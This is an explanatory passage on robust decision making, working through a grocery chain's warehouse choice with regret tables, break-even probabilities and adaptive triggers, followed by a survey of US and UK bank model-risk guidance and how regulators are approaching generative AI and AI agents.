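In robust decision making, planners start with a possible plan and simulate it in hundreds or thousands of futures. They search the results for the conditions in which the plan fails, then try to improve it or find one that performs better. Planners usually agree on a forecast before they look for the best plan. With this method, they don't have to agree on probabilities at the start and can instead ask how likely the bad conditions would have to be to change the decision.

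Suppose, for example, that the grocery chain must choose between one large automated warehouse (plan A) and two smaller ones (plan B). The table gives each plan's yearly profit in millions and its regret, which is the profit of the best plan in that kind of year minus the plan's own profit.

| | Normal year | Weak demand | Long closure of a warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit, plan A | 100 | 90 | −80 |
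| Profit, plan B | 75 | 70 | 40 |
| Regret, plan A | 0 | 0 | 120 |
| Regret, plan B | 25 | 20 | 0 |

If the probabilities are 60%, 35% and 5%, the average profits are

A: 0.60 × 100 + 0.35 × 90 − 0.05 × 80 = 87.5

B: 0.60 × 75 + 0.35 × 70 + 0.05 × 40 = 71.5

Plan A is better on average, but its maximum regret is 120 million, compared with 25 million for plan B. A planner who wants the lowest maximum regret would choose plan B.

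The choice between them depends on the probability of a long closure, p. In years without one, plan A earns about 23.2 million more on average, if normal years and years of weak demand keep the same proportions. In a year with a closure, it earns 120 million less. The plans are equally good when

23.2 × (1 − p) = 120 × p, so p ≈ 16%

The chain therefore only needs to know whether the probability is above or below 16%, but even that can be hard to establish. By the rule for clean records, ten years without a long closure are compatible with a yearly probability of up to 26%. The chain would need 17 such years to rule out 16% at 95% confidence.

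### Objections to robust plans

Robustness can be expensive. Over 20 years with one long closure, plan B would earn 320 million less in total than plan A. That is a high price for avoiding one bad year, unless the loss of 80 million would bankrupt the chain. Plan A's higher average would then matter little, because the chain might not survive to earn it.

A plan's maximum regret also depends on which other plans it is being compared with. Suppose someone adds a speculative plan C that earns 200 million in a normal year and loses 300 million in any other. Plan B's maximum regret rises to 125 million, while plan A's stays at 120 million. Plan A now has the lowest maximum regret, although A and B themselves have not changed and few people would choose C.

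The planners still choose which futures to include. If they add a year of very high wages, in which plan A earns 60 million and plan B loses 100 million because it needs more staff, plan B's maximum regret becomes 160 million. Simulating thousands of futures makes them less likely to miss such a year, but only if they thought to vary wages.

### Plans with preset triggers

An adaptive plan specifies when to change course. The chain could build the large warehouse, keep an option to rent a second one, and rent it if breakdowns exceed ten hours in a month. Setting this trigger in advance avoids an argument about whether the breakdowns are serious enough to act on.

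Suppose switching in time leaves a profit of 70 million in a normal year, 65 million with weak demand and 20 million with a long closure. The trigger gives timely warning of 80% of closures and a false alarm in 10% of other years. The average profit in each kind of year is

Normal: 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 70 = 97

Weak demand: 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 65 = 87.5

Long closure: 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 80 = 0

With the original probabilities, the adaptive plan averages 88.8 million, slightly more than plan A. If the probability of a closure is 16%, it averages about 78 million, compared with 68 million for either A or B.

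The adaptive plan's advantage depends on an accurate trigger and a cheap option. At the original probabilities, the adaptive plan would be worse than plan A if the option cost more than 1.3 million a year. It would also be worse if false alarms occurred in more than about 15% of years, even if the option were free. When the trigger misses a closure, the chain still loses 80 million.

### Model-risk guidance for banks

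Bank regulators have written detailed guidance on model risk, the potential for harm from faulty models or misuse of their output. From 2011, the main American text was the Federal Reserve's letter SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the deposit insurer FDIC replaced it on 17 April 2026.

The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Banks should generally validate a model before they first use it, and independent experts should have enough influence to get changes made. Banks should then keep comparing the model's output with real results. The guidance also recommends looking at risk across models, since several may rely on the same data or assumptions. The guidance isn't enforceable, and regulators won't criticise a bank just for departing from it. They may still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or violations of the law.

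The guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents because the regulators consider them new and rapidly evolving. Each bank has to decide on suitable controls for them. The guidance also excludes fixed-rule software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. That would probably exclude an order router like Knight's.

KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) reported in April that the regulators planned to request information about generative AI and AI agents. In November the OCC (2026) published a framework to help its examiners assess these systems, which it calls "Super Intelligence". The framework ties the strength of controls to the consequences of failure rather than to technical sophistication. A simple rule-based agent that can initiate transactions may therefore need stricter controls than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafts. National Law Review's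 *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* notes that the framework creates no new requirements, but that banks should consider procedures to suspend an AI system or reverse its harmful actions.

British guidance has a wider scope. The PRA's principles took effect in May 2024 for banks, building societies and certain investment firms that are allowed to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. The principles apply to every model that informs business decisions, whatever the technology, so they don't exclude generative AI. Firms should also consider applying the relevant parts to complex decision rules that don't count as models but have a material effect on decisions. The PRA's *Low Impact Amendments Finalisation April 2026* (2026) clarified the principles without changing the policy. It also told these firms to assess their management of stress-test models against the principles.

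Principles can apply to generative AI without settling how to validate it. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that several participants in discussions with banks and insurers in late 2025 found the PRA's principles pragmatic. But several also said that traditional validation, which examines how a model turns inputs into outputs, would not be sustainable as generative AI and agents spread. Some suggested concentrating on testing, monitoring and limits on what the whole system can do. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, said in June 2026 that its frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents", according to CNA.

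The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms treat their customers, published examples of good and poor AI practice in October 2026. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* reports that the regulator expects firms to stress-test AI systems, maintain fallbacks and understand their reliance on a single model. The FCA also wants firms to report near misses, which could eventually provide some of the missing evidence about which protections work. In the survey that Lewis Silkin summarises, 80% of firms were already using AI agents, but only 2% had given any of them broad autonomy.
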